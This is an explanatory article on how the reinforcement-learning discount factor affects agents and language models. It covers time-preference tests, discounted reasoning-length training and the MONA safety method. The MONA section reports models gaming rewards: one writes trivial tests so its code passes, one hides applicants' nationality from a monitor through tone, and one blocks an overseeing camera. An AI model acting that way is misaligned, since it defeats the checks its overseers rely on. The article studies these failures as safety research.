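Turner restricts the essay to policy-gradient methods such as PPO that don't plan with a model of the environment, and suggests that the key factor is how much of the agent's computation is search done while acting. On that reasoning, γ is most clearly a preference when the agent is a planner that searches for the highest discounted return.

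Others think reward is the target more often than this. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, cites the writer gwern as holding this view for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. A common argument is that training selects policies that get more reward, and a policy that anticipates reward will often get more than one that follows habits. If so, a capable agent trained on discounted return might learn to discount future reward by a factor of roughly γ per step, even in new tasks.

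Turner replies that selecting agents for something need not make them pursue it, since evolution selected animals for genetic fitness and they don't pursue it. The selection argument is also weaker for actor-critic agents, because the uncorrected update doesn't select exactly for discounted return. But in a later note, Turner accepts that a pretrained language model may already have thoughts about reward that training could reinforce, and treats the question as empirical.

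The essay defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. The dispute about γ would be easier to test if time preference were also defined by an agent's choices. An agent would have a time preference if it reliably took a smaller, sooner reward over a larger, later one when the options differed in no other way.

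### Testing an agent's time preference

The standard test offers a series of choices between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) uses this method, which comes from behavioural economics, to separate the effect of delay from the effects of reward size, effort and planning. An agent that discounts at γ = 0.99 per step should be indifferent between a reward of 1 now, 2.7 in 100 steps and 7.5 in 200 steps.

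Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, ran a version of this test within a longer task. Their agents moved between two patches in a simulated 3D world. A patch gave less reward the longer an agent stayed, and it refilled as soon as the agent entered the other patch. An agent therefore had to choose between taking a small reward now and walking without reward to a larger one.

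To maximize reward per step over a long period, a forager should leave a patch when its current rate of reward falls below the average for the whole environment. This rule is called the marginal value theorem. Discounting favours a longer stay, because the walk to the next patch delays the larger rewards there. For the rewards in this task and a 50-step walk, the best time to leave is after about 86 steps without discounting and 109 steps at γ = 0.99.

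Wispinski and colleagues trained 12 agents with an actor-critic method, three at each of four discount factors (γ). The agents stayed an average of 15.8 steps longer than the undiscounted rule prescribed, and each increase of 0.001 in γ reduced this excess by about 2.8 steps. They stayed an average of only 0.9 steps past the best leaving time for their own discount factors, which the researchers estimated by simulation. This difference was not statistically significant.

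Clumsy movement or poor exploration could make agents stay too long at any discount factor, so the link between overstaying and γ is the most informative result. But both views of γ predict this link. The distances between patches in the test were also within the training range, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agents would be equally impatient in a different task.

Researchers have also asked language models to choose between a smaller sum of money sooner and a larger sum later. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models did not show the pattern expected of normal discounting, in which waiting becomes less attractive as the delay grows and more attractive as the premium grows. These results provide little evidence about γ, because developers train nearly all language models without a discount, and a delay described in a prompt is not a delay between an action and its reward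 in training.

A more decisive test would be to train copies of one agent that differ only in γ, then offer them choices in tasks unlike those they trained on. If γ becomes a general preference, the copies should trade reward against delay at different rates, roughly in line with their discount factors. If γ affects only credit assignment, there is no reason to expect that pattern. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind.

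### Discounting in language models

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and reinforcement learning usually treats each token as an action. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all training frameworks set γ to 1, which is safe because responses have a limited length. Many tasks give a single reward at the end, and with γ = 1 this reward counts equally for every token, regardless of the response's length. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the expected return is the model's accuracy.

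The survey defines a discounted return but omits the outer discount factor from the policy gradient theorem. This error, which Nota and Thomas had found in earlier papers, has no effect when γ = 1.

There is also a technical reason to avoid discounting. Many developers have replaced the critic with group averages, as *Group Policy Gradient* does. *SeeUPO* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method's gradient estimates are unbiased without discounting but biased with it.

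*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) uses a discount to shorten the reasoning that models write before they answer. It multiplies the reward for a correct answer by γ^K, where K is the number of reasoning tokens. Here the designer cares about speed, because every token takes time and money, and accuracy, the usual score, doesn't measure either. The discounted objective can therefore be closer to the designer's goal than accuracy is.

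If a policy succeeds with probability p and its successful responses have an average length of L steps, then for γ close to 1

J_γ ≈ p · [1 − (1−γ)(L−1)].

The best policy is therefore the most accurate one, and the length of successful responses matters only between equally accurate policies. Ayoub and colleagues prove this for any finite set of policies when γ is above the set's Blackwell threshold, beyond which raising γ no longer changes which policy is best.

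They trained four models with and without a discount and tested them on mathematics problems. Lengths in the table are average numbers of tokens.

| Model | Test | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, γ < 1 | Length, γ = 1 | Length, γ < 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
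| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.0% | 61.0% | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4 | MINERVA | 28.5% | 29.9% | 554 | 318 |
| Phi-4 | OLYMPIAD | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.0% | 59.5% | 737 | 582 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.0% | 10.7% | 891 | 700 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | MINERVA | 27.2% | 27.4% | 522 | 437 |
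| Qwen2.5 14B | OLYMPIAD | 35.1% | 34.8% | 798 | 684 |

Responses became 13% to 43% shorter, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.3 percentage points. Some of the accuracy gains may be noise, because AIME 2025 has only 30 problems and Phi-4's improvement there amounts to less than two problems.

Ayoub and colleagues tried several discount factors (γ) for each model and dataset, kept those whose training accuracy at least matched the undiscounted run, and reported the one with the shortest responses. Because they required this accuracy in training, the finding is that a suitable γ existed and that its accuracy largely carried over to the tests. When they varied γ for a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, lower values reliably shortened its responses but could also make it less accurate.

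Yeo, Tong and colleagues found worse effects from a discount in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025). They trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had already learned to write long chains of reasoning. The model received a reward based on whether its answer was correct and a penalty for repeating itself, each with its own discount factor. The table shows accuracy with the penalty's discount factor fixed at 0.99.

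| Discount factor for correctness | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro-1k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 50.4% | 3.5% | 20.6% | 32.4% |
| 1 | 57.8% | 3.8% | 24.5% | 33.3% |
| 0.999 | 55.2% | 1.7% | 18.5% | 32.0% |
| 0.99 | 47.9% | 0.2% | 15.6% | 25.5% |

Training at γ = 0.99 left the model less accurate than before on all four tests. Lower discount factors also made the model abandon approaches sooner when those approaches didn't quickly lead to an answer. Yeo and colleagues measured this by counting how often the model wrote "alternatively", which is a rough guide to changes of approach. They suggest that too little of the reward reached the intermediate steps that a correct solution needs.

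The two studies applied the discount differently. Ayoub and colleagues gave every token in a response the same discounted reward, so the first step of a solution received as much credit as the last. This amounts to undiscounted training on a reward that falls as the response gets longer. Yeo and colleagues discounted the reward according to its distance from each token, as in the uncorrected update, so early tokens received much less credit than late ones. This difference may partly explain why the results differed, although the models, rewards and discount factors differed too.

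The model in Yeo and colleagues' experiment behaved as if it were impatient, but it could have behaved the same way without preferring early answers if training gave it only weak credit for persisting.

### Short horizons chosen for safety

Some researchers shorten an agent's horizon because they don't fully trust the reward. Reward hacking occurs when an agent earns a high reward in a way that its designer would reject. Some hacks take several steps, with early actions that raise the reward only later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes removing the incentive for such plans by training each action only on its immediate reward, which is equivalent to γ = 0.

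A purely short-sighted agent would be of little use in many tasks. The method, whose full name is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, therefore adds a reward for actions that an overseer expects to be useful later. The agent can learn long plans, but only those whose steps look good to the overseer in advance. Farquhar and colleagues compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same rewards for both, in three tasks:

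- **Writing tests and code.** A language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made its code easy to pass. The short-sighted version earned less reward in training but wrote code that did better on separate, high-quality tests.
- **Reviewing loans.** A model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the correct decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary, and a monitor failed to catch this. The short-sighted version did about as well as is possible without using nationality.
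- **Moving boxes.** An agent on a grid earned 1 for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it saw this happen. With a long horizon, the agent blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both into the hole. The short-sighted version pushed in one box, as intended.

In the box task, longer horizons made cheating more likely. When the overseer's approval was less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but some horizons still gave good performance without cheating.

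Approval must not depend on what happens after the action. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on the decisions of a fixed copy of the model, the hidden use of nationality returned.

The method's main drawback is that the agent can't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognize. Farquhar and colleagues cite a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a mistake to experts but proved brilliant. The method also doesn't prevent single-step hacks, and the agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action. For these reasons, they did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited. They proposed it for future systems whose plans people may be unable to evaluate.

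Setting γ to 0 doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour either. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests this with a game in which an agent either cooperates or defects at each step. Defecting raises the current reward by 0.5 but lowers the next one by 1. A short-sighted agent should therefore defect, even though always defecting earns −0.5 per step and always cooperating earns 0.

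A simple policy-gradient method with γ = 0 almost always learned to defect. But Q-learning with γ = 0 cooperated about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. The Q-learning agent couldn't observe its previous action but usually repeated it, so it tended to cooperate just after cooperating, when rewards were higher. This made cooperation seem more rewarding than it was as a single action.

Cooperation also appeared when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains many agents at once and repeatedly replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. Each agent still learned with γ = 0, but selection between agents favoured those that cooperated. Moving the agents between copies of the environment largely removed the cooperation in this game, because an agent no longer benefited from its own earlier cooperation. This remedy did not work well in a simulation of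 news recommendation.

Researchers who try several discount factors and keep the agent with the highest undiscounted score apply a weaker form of this selection. Their choice favours policies with a high J_1, even though each agent trained with a discount.
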